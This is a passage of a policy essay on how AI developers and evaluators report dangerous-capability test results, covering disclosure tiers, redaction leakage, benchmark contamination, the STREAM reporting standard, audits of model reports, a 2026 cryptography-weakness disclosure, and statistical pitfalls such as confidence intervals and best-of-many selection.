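These methods hide less when only a few developers take part. Suppose there are two, and each knows its own score. If the evaluator publishes only the higher score, the lower-scoring developer learns exactly how far behind it is, while the other learns only that it is ahead. If the evaluator publishes how many of the two models completed each task, each developer can subtract its own result to work out the other's. But the public still can't tell which developer has the dangerous model. Pooling results therefore works better with many models, and is more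 useful for issuing a general warning than for checking a particular company.

Secrecy can also harm safety researchers. Another commenter thought that some of them were unprepared for early AI agents because cautious colleagues had kept quiet, while people working on capabilities discussed the subject freely.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

An attacker gains more from details than from a score, so advice about misuse focuses on which details to withhold. The most specific scheme is in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. It sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers, for the public, for trusted networks, and for the few parties responsible for preventing harm.

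| Tier and item | What the forum recommends | May the result change the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| **Public:** research question | State it clearly | No |
| Scientific domain | Name the field and perhaps the branch, such as virology | No, but testers may hide the branch |
| High-level methods | Describe the type of test and give one safe example question | No |
| Methods for public benchmarks | Publish in full | No |
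| Participants | Describe their expertise and their experience with the model | No, but testers may give less detail |
| Models tested | Name them without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| Example tasks | Publish harmless ones | Yes |
| Method of analysis | Explain how the testers calculated the figures | Yes |
| Main findings | Give accuracy, human scores and the general level of risk, with and without safeguards | Yes |
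| Public benchmark results | Publish in full | No |
| Limitations | Admit problems such as small samples | No |
| **Trusted networks:** full threat models | Share detailed accounts of how someone could cause harm | Yes |
| In-depth methods | Share sensitive or proprietary parts of the test | No |
| Detailed analysis | Share what the results imply about real harm | Yes |
| Model enhancements | Share how testers improved the model's performance | Yes |
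| **Private:** specific vulnerabilities | Tell those who can fix them or need to act | Yes |
| Training data | Keep private any data used to improve the model in the tested subject | No |
| Private datasets | Show them only to developers, evaluators or security bodies that need them | No |

The forum calls the scheme precautionary because information is shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. Some restrictions can expire. For example, testers may share a vulnerability more widely after the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

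The scheme is weakest in its treatment of model enhancements, the techniques testers use to elicit a model's best performance. A low score may only reflect weak elicitation, so readers need to know what the testers tried. The forum acknowledges that many experts want these details to be public, and suggests a compromise in which testers publish the number of hours they spent or the general kind of tools they used. This is much more useful to readers than publishing nothing, and it helps an attacker very little.

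The trusted networks can also include other AI developers, which are the competitors in the race model. A developer worried about both misuse and competition could instead send a detailed analysis to a government body or an outside evaluator.

### When a redaction gives the result away

Eight of the 18 items are marked to show that their tier may depend on the result. For example, the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to name the model unless they have found an exploitable weakness in it that could significantly increase biological risk. The advice makes sense for a single report, but a reader who knows the rule can learn something from the missing name.

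Suppose testers run 1,000 evaluations, and 100 reveal a dangerous weakness. The testers leave out the model's name in 90 of these. They also leave it out in some of the 900 harmless cases, for commercial reasons.

| Harmless reports with no name | All reports with no name | Chance that a report with no name hides a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 450 | 540 | 17% |
| 810 | 900 | 10% |

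Before seeing a report, a reader would put the chance of a weakness at 10%. A missing name leaves that estimate unchanged only in the last row, where testers omit names from harmless reports as often as from dangerous ones. To conceal 90 weaknesses, they then have to remove a useful fact from 810 harmless reports.

Readers can also infer withheld details by comparing reports. If a developer named the branch of biology in three reports and omits it from the fourth, readers will suspect that the model did well in something alarming. They can identify an unnamed model just as easily by elimination. If a developer sells five models and a report names four as safe, readers will conclude that the fifth is unsafe.

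A redaction (the removal of a passage before publication) can reveal that there was something to hide. This does the most damage when the testers wanted to hide the result itself. If they have already published a high level of risk, readers learn nothing new from the redaction, and the method stays secret. OpenAI took this approach in September 2026, when it announced Astra's top rating for cybersecurity risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company also said that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities. The announcement creates an attention hazard, but it gives customers and officials the warning they need.

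The forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check such a claim, and the details are less dangerous if the claim is true. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, testers may publish only the overall level of risk. This division is sensible, but it makes a very short report a sign of danger, so testers should publish the level of risk openly and not rely on a short report to conceal it.

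For other details, testers can avoid the leak by deciding what to omit before they see the results and omitting the same things every time. They can also state what they left out and why, and have a third party vouch for the omitted details, as the reporting standard STREAM proposes.

### Three audiences

Canada's innovation department, ISED, takes a more open approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by members of the network of government AI institutes. Its default is to maximise transparency and withhold specific things for specific reasons, whereas the Frontier Model Forum requires confidence that information is safe before it spreads. The two approaches would treat many items the same way, but when nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, the Canadian default favours publishing it and the forum's favours withholding it.

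ISED divides readers into three audiences:

- The public gets enough to understand the result, with as little risk of misuse as possible.
- Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
- Developers or owners of the system may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, so that they can fix them.

If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples. For tests that try to get around a model's safeguards, it asks evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information released. The calculation about missing names is a simple example of such an analysis.

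Both schemes leave open the hard question of who counts as trusted. An evaluator that shares a result with only one friendly reviewer could claim to have followed either one. The public should at least learn which bodies saw the withheld material.

### Spoiled tests

Publishing a test's questions can ruin the test even if the questions are harmless. Developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of published benchmarks, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model may recall answers it couldn't have worked out, so its score is too high and no longer predicts how it would do on new problems.

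One precaution is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that test makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test files. But this precaution depends on developers doing the search, and it fails if someone copies the questions to another website without the string.

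A stronger method is to keep some of the questions secret. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, split at random into 200 public questions and 200 held-out ones that only the evaluator can see. If a model answers 80% of the public questions correctly but only 60% of the held-out ones, contamination is the likely explanation, and 60% is the better estimate of its ability. If the model had memorised a share f of the public answers and got 60% of the rest right, then f + 0.6(1 − f) = 0.8, so f is about one half.

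The held-out set has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of 20 percentage points with 200 questions in each half, but could easily do so with only 20 in each.

ISED gives another reason to hold back a large proportion of the questions. Developers can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. Because the held-out questions resemble the public ones, the model improves on both, and the gap between its two scores that would have revealed the problem disappears. ISED therefore proposes that evaluators not share benchmark datasets in full, though it notes that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

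When test questions are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in the answer key or judge whether the questions test what the evaluator claims. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so their secrecy depends on the developer's promise not to keep them. ISED suggests that impartial third parties hold the questions. Those parties could also let a few outside experts inspect the questions and publish their opinion of them.

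Contamination is easier to repair than misuse. An evaluator can replace a spoiled test, but can't take back a dangerous method that thousands of people have copied. It makes sense to publish a few example questions, even though they will end up in training data, and to be much stricter about examples that could help someone cause harm.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. Two disclosures in 2026 show how the same developer can reasonably publish one finding and withhold another.

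In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them let specialists examine the work without putting anyone at immediate risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that such results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone can test a complete attack by running it, but a partial improvement is harder to confirm, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to make sure it proves the right statement.

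By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were also discussing more serious findings with the US government. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that these conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had made unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. They thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so.

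Outsiders had to guess whether the companies were withholding dangerous results. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) mentioned speculation that they were and gave a reason to suspect that they weren't. A week later, the companies confirmed that they had been withholding them. Their silence had been ambiguous in the way Dye's model describes.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official warnings published on 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, though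 both can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate.

The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December, however, the NSA disputed these reports, which rely on unnamed sources, and said that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

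On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. It contains these disclosures and omissions:

| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Researchers at both companies separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | The methods |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet | The affected algorithms |
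| They are not an immediate threat to the public | The evidence for that judgement |
| New standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected | The exact dates of the discoveries |
| Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 | The names of the models |

Withholding the names of the affected algorithms harms defenders less than one might expect, because the advice is to move to the new standards whichever algorithms are affected. Naming the safe standards narrows down where the weaknesses might be, but organisations need to know which standards to adopt. A redaction does little harm when readers can act well without the missing detail. It does more harm to people who can't move quickly and need to know whether they are exposed, such as holders of bitcoin. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies didn't say whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's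 signatures was affected.

The week also shows an attention hazard. Nobody published an attack, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher were already circulating. The alarm came partly from several partial announcements in four days, and one agreed statement at the start would probably have caused less alarm. Saying nothing would have delayed the alarm, but it would also have given organisations no reason to hurry.

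Outsiders can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat. If the companies had a complete attack, they could prove it by solving a challenge set by someone else, without revealing how. They report no such attack, so the evidence is an argument about what might be possible, and a reviewer would have to see that argument to judge it. The best available check is for independent cryptographers to read it in confidence and publish their verdict. Government experts can do part of this, but the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so it may want a weakness to stay secret. The companies plan to bring forward their own switch by several years, which is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, because moving early is expensive.

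Publishing the methods could also spoil later tests. Developers want to know whether a new model can find such weaknesses by itself. If the methods were in its training data, it might succeed just by reproducing them.

Withholding a finding is different from not looking for it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research. She says attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, because people can trust a system only after it has survived them, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she didn't think the recent findings showed that current encryption was failing.

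Her argument is strong if adversaries are likely to make the same discoveries themselves. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this, although they didn't say they had found the same ones. The argument is weaker if adversaries are more likely to steal the work, which VandeHei reports was one fear among intelligence officials. A company that never does the research has nothing to steal, but it also can't warn anyone, and better security addresses theft more directly than avoiding the research does. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

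The companies gave no date for publishing the methods. A fixed delay, such as the 12 months in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, would be risky because many organisations will take longer than that to change their encryption. Even after they do, messages recorded earlier would remain exposed. The companies could instead name conditions for publication, such as a certain level of adoption of the new standards, and ask an independent body to decide when they have been met.

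## What a capability report must contain for outsiders to check it

Readers could act on the joint statement about cryptography without checking it, but developers' claims about their own models need checking. If a company says its model is too weak to help a terrorist, outsiders need to know how the company reached that conclusion before they rely on it.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed list of what a report should contain, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Version 1, from August 2025, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though many would suit other subjects too.

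| Part of the report | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability tested and the danger it relates to; which scores would show that the model has or lacks it; an example question and answer |
| Test and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for an AI grader, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone checked its grades |
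| Elicitation (3) | The model versions; the safeguards in place and any attempts to get around them; the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
| Performance (3) | Summary scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | The human participants, their scores and their working conditions, or else a reason for having no human comparison and another point of reference |
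| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; a forecast for the near future; the time staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Not every criterion applies to every test. A multiple-choice test, for example, needs no graders. For each applicable criterion, a report scores 1 for satisfying it, 0.5 for meeting a stated minimum and 0 otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer can't leave out the human scores because they appear in the benchmark's original paper.

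Developers may omit sensitive details without losing credit, as long as they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. A statement that the third party received the prompts is much weaker evidence than a statement that it tried to write better prompts and couldn't.

### The question and the danger behind it

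A report should begin with the question the testers wanted to answer. For example, they might ask whether a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request, which is a different question from whether it ever does so when someone asks in hundreds of ways. ISED recommends that testers also describe the use they have in mind.

For dangerous capabilities, STREAM also requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what help they would need from AI. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for many such people, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is relevant.

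Without the threat model, an outsider can't check how relevant the test is to the danger. A low score on a quiz about the history of biological weapons wouldn't be reassuring if the real obstacle to making them is laboratory skill. In July 2025, the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recommended that Anthropic explain how each of its tests related to a specific risk.

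### The test and its answer key

Outsiders who don't know the form of the questions can't tell how hard the test was or whether two scores are comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better.

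SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI named the format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But few readers would have guessed how much the format mattered.

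An example question shows readers what skill the test requires. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for facts or for planning, or whether a general summary would count as a good answer. STREAM lets testers black out dangerous parts of an example, such as the name of a pathogen.

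Outsiders also need to know who or what graded any open-ended answers. AI graders tend to favour models from their own family, according to research that McCaslin and colleagues cite. If a developer used one of its own models to grade without saying so, outsiders couldn't allow for that bias.

### The model and the effort to draw out its abilities

Developers often test several versions of a model before release, and an early version may be weaker than the one customers get. A reader who doesn't know which version was tested can't tell whether the score applies to the product. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. To get full credit under STREAM, a developer that tested only an earlier version must estimate how much that version differs from the released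 one.

How testers elicit a model's abilities can matter even more. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, METR got a score of 0.51 from a version of Claude that scored 0.21 in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, but it didn't explain the gap. One Google DeepMind model's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

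STREAM requires a report to list the prompting methods, tools and sampling strategies used, so that outsiders can judge whether a low score is due to weak elicitation. For full credit, the report must also state the limits on time and computing power.

### Results before and after mitigations

A model with its safeguards on may fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should report results before and after adding safeguards, because seeing the two together leads to different decisions than seeing only one. Those decisions depend heavily on who can access the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

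| | The model refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | Possibly safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Possibly safe as a restricted online service, if the weights stay secure | Unsafe to release without stronger safeguards |

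They illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
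|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) summarize the work in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, where they set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, o1 could be safe as a restricted service, and the other two models present less risk. Anyone who saw only the chemistry scores would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equally dangerous.

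The thresholds are arbitrary, as the summary states. If the knowledge threshold were 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerous. The sample is also small. Each request counts for about 2.6 percentage points, so the difference between 10% and 15% is only two requests. The gap between GPT-4o and the other models is much too large to dismiss because of the small sample.

Switching the safeguards off doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 did better with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. The higher of the two scores is the better lower bound on what a model can do.

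One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if the model can't do anything dangerous, it doesn't matter whether it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates still show whether the safeguards are ready for a more capable model. They concede that making a version without safeguards can create a security risk, and they propose restricting access to that version.

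Developers have since found it harder to argue that their models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They justify releasing those models by citing safeguards and measures to protect the weights from theft, so outsiders can't assess that justification from capability scores alone.

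### The human comparison

A score of 60% means little to readers who don't know how people do on the same test. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took the harder version of that test.

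Outsiders also need to know who the experts were and how they worked. Experts who are tired, badly paid or outside their own field will get low scores, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If a developer has no human comparison, STREAM requires it to explain why and offer a substitute, such as a specialist panel's judgement. Comparing each model only with the one before is risky, since small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous level without any single one looking alarming.

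### The result and what would have changed the conclusion

A report should give each score with its uncertainty and the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the best run to be the most useful figures in most cases. The average shows how the model usually performs, and the best run matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Including results under other conditions, such as with extra tools, makes selective reporting harder.

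The developer then has to explain how the scores led to its conclusion. OpenAI wrote in its o3 report that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On three of the four biological tests in the report, o3 matched or beat the human experts. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold but didn't explain why. That conclusion may have been right, but a reader couldn't reach it from the evidence in the report.

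Developers should also say what result would have changed their minds, and whether they decided this before the test. Otherwise, a company could see a score of 70% and then decide that danger starts at 80%. STREAM gives full credit to developers that state whether they registered their interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Anthropic has published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how results would combine to raise or lower the overall level of risk.

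Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a fixed rule. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that such developers publish examples of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected. A developer could still change its interpretation later, but readers would see the change.

The remaining criteria help outsiders judge how carefully the company reached its decision. If staff had only two days to consider the results, or if three of eight specialists disagreed with the conclusion, readers have reason to be more cautious. But requiring companies to publish disagreements could make staff reluctant to put their doubts in writing.

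### Conflicts of interest

Evaluators may depend on a developer for money or access, so ISED recommends that they disclose their relationship with the developer and any interest they have in the result. Without this disclosure, readers can't judge how much independent confirmation a finding needs.

STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest. It requires developers to state their role in creating a benchmark and the affiliations of graders, but an outside evaluator could satisfy all 28 criteria without saying who paid for the work. The gap is surprising because McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's selective funding of friendly scientists. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) complained that the outside reviewers of AI companies weren't truly independent.

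### How other checklists differ

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of AI evaluations and presents a short summary card for general-purpose models. The card is easier to read than a STREAM report and covers more subjects, but in less detail. ISED's list is the most general and applies to any kind of evaluation.

| Item | STREAM | EvalCards | ISED |
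|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Specific threat | Name of the ability | Intent and context of use |
| Example question | Required | No field | Suggested for sensitive datasets |
| Elicitation | Detailed methods | Prompting method | Prompts and settings |
| Human comparison | Required, or a reason | No field | Not listed |
| Uncertainty | Required | No field | Required |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Required | No field | Not listed |
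| Conflicts of interest | Partly covered | Names outside evaluators | Required |
| Languages tested | Not listed | Required | Recommended |
| A way to challenge the result | Not listed | Required | Not listed |

Under EvalCards, developers would link to a form for reporting errors, name the team responsible and publish a timetable for replies. This is a strength, because a reader who finds a mistake in a report that meets every STREAM criterion may have nobody to tell.

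Filling in the cards also exposes gaps. Dhar and colleagues made one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could not find the scoring measure for six of its 11 capability benchmarks, and they found no safety results.

NIST, the US standards agency, has a narrower project. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reports that the draft recommends including measures of uncertainty and qualifying claims suitably. The draft's practices are voluntary. The international guide from NAAIMES also covers automated tests, but it doesn't cover interpreting the results, which has been the weakest part of developers' reports.

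### Audits of real reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed available at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and the other seven were met by none.

The reporting on individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria than these totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test in the Opus report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Developers could improve their reports a good deal just by copying each other. For instance, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give the uncertainty of its virology score, but the other two included a human comparison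 that it left out.

No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral judges of its criteria. They did invite the companies' safety teams to object, and considered the replies before settling the scores.

A company that publishes an incomplete report may still have made the right decision, because weak evidence can justify a precaution even when it can't show that a model is safe. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that benchmarks quickly become too easy and reveal little about real danger. But the evidence did make the danger plausible, so Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards.

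Epoch AI also found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of biological testing at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Version 1 of STREAM doesn't cover uplift studies or attempts by specialists to provoke dangerous answers, so a company can score well even if much of its evidence goes unexamined.

A broader audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). But the organisers had changed some indicators and made others stricter, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. The index also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, so a company could publish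 excellent test reports and still get a low score.

Some reports have improved since. When Meta released Llama 3.1, it described its chemical, biological and nuclear testing to the public in a single sentence, which said it had found no meaningful uplift. For a later model, Muse Spark, Meta produced a separate safety and preparedness report, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines. OpenAI's report on *GPT-5.5 Instant* prevents an obvious misreading of its error rates by explaining that the company built a test of disallowed answers around cases its existing models handled badly, so the rates don't represent ordinary use.

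The policies behind the reports have improved less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a threshold, readers can't tell what result would have stopped a release.

### Cost, box-ticking and immature methods

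Meeting reporting standards takes staff time, often just before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the burden by asking mainly for facts that a careful tester already has, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a template, and companies that hire outside testers can ask those testers to fill in the parts they know best.

Collecting new evidence costs more than writing it up. In STREAM's invented example, 15 experts may each spend up to eight hours on a test at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. That is a trivial sum for a leading developer but not for a university group. STREAM lets developers leave out a human comparison if they explain that it was too expensive, and a developer with a weaker model can compare it with a leading model instead.

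Box-ticking is a more serious problem. STREAM measures the quality of the report, not the test, so a developer could describe a useless test perfectly and get full marks. A single total also hides which item is missing. Suppose two reports each satisfy 27 of 28 criteria, but the first lacks a forecast for the next six months and the second lacks any account of elicitation. Outsiders would have a fair chance of checking the result only in the first report.

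The same problem affects an online tool from EvalEval, a group of evaluation researchers. The tool puts a badge on each model's page, such as "36%, 14 / 39 reported". The badge helps readers quickly find poorly documented models, but a company could raise its percentage by filling in the easiest fields. Auditors should publish the list of missing items beside any total.

A standard could also keep developers using methods that researchers expect to replace. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation, and McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM as the field develops. The risk is smaller if a standard specifies what developers must report but lets them choose the test. For example, it could require them to say how they graded whatever test they used, rather than require them all to use the same virology quiz, which would soon be a mistake.

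### The same result, reported badly and well

Suppose that a fictional developer has tested a model called Heron 3. A poor entry in its report might read:

> Heron 3 scored 38% on our internal virology test, well below expert level. We therefore consider the biological risk to be low.

A better entry would be longer, but it would still fit on a page:

> We tested whether Heron 3 could replace an expert adviser for a novice trying to grow a dangerous virus. Failed laboratory work is a major obstacle for novices, so the test has 120 questions about experiments that went wrong. An answer counts only if it includes every correct option. One of the easier questions describes a cell culture that turned cloudy overnight and asks which of five checks would help to find the cause. We tested the version we later released, with its safeguards off and with web search. We tried 12 prompts on 20 practice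 questions, chose the best and ran the full test five times. The average score was 38%, with a range of 30% to 46% to allow for chance, and the best run scored 43%. With its safeguards on, the model refused 102 questions and got 7 right (6%). Fourteen virologists with PhDs averaged 61% on the same questions, with two days to answer and web search but no AI. We conclude that Heron 3 gives worse troubleshooting advice than an expert. The test doesn't measure planning or hands-on skill, so it can't show by itself that the risk is low. Before the test, we told the national AI institute that we would treat a score of 50% or more as a sign of danger. One of our six reviewers wanted a threshold of 40%, and we will test the model again in three months. We paid the company that wrote the questions. We have left out our prompts and the names of the viruses, but the institute has read both and states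 that its own staff could not get a higher score from the model.

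## How to state a score without misleading

A report can meet every criterion on a checklist and still mislead people, because most of them will see only its headline number. For example, a developer might announce that its new model scored 87% on a test where a competitor's scored 83%. Both figures could be correct even if the models are equally good or the competitor's is better.

### Chance

Suppose a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. A different 100 questions of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. A confidence interval is a range around a score that shows how far this kind of luck could have moved it. ISED uses this example and gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

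The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the interval, produces the same figures. If a model gets a proportion p of n questions right, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.83 and n = 100, this comes to (0.849 ± 0.076)/1.038, or about 74% to 89%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate.

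A model with 87 correct answers has an interval of 79% to 92%, which overlaps a good deal with the first. Overlap is only a rough guide, so it is better to compare two models by calculating an interval for the difference between their scores. The table does this for models that each answered their own random set of questions.

| Questions per model | Interval for 83% | Interval for 87% | Interval for the lead |
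|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% to 89% | 79% to 92% | −6 to +14 points |
| 1,000 | 80.5% to 85.2% | 84.8% to 88.9% | +0.9 to +7.1 points |

With 100 questions, the higher-scoring model could be six points worse. Two models that are both right 85% of the time would score four or more points apart in nearly half of 100-question comparisons. With 1,000 questions, the two models' separate intervals still overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between their scores no longer includes zero, which is good evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

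Developers usually test both models on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Suppose one model got 83 right and the other got 87. The result most favourable to the second model is that it got the same 83 right and four more. But if the models were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same model one time in eight, as often as a coin lands the same way up four times in a row. So even in that case, the scores don't establish which model is better.

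The remedy is to publish each score with its interval, and any claim that one system outranks another with the interval for the difference between their scores. Testers can also narrow an interval by asking more questions, but halving its width takes four times as many. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

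An interval allows only for luck. It doesn't widen if the answer key is wrong or if contamination has made the score too high.

### Publishing the best of many scores

A developer often has several versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are equally good, each answers its own random set of 100 questions, and the developer publishes only the highest score. On average, that score will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true success rate. If the true rate is 83%, one standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or 3.76 percentage points, so the published score will be nearly 6 points too high on average.

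| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain with 100 questions | Gain with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.4 points | 2.7 points |

The public would see a score of about 89% from a model that is right 83% of the time. The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the developer would have published any score. The gap is smaller if every version answers the same questions, since an easy set raises all their scores.

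A developer can fix the problem by publishing every version's score. It can also retest the top-scoring version on new questions and publish only that result, which will on average equal the version's true score of 83%.

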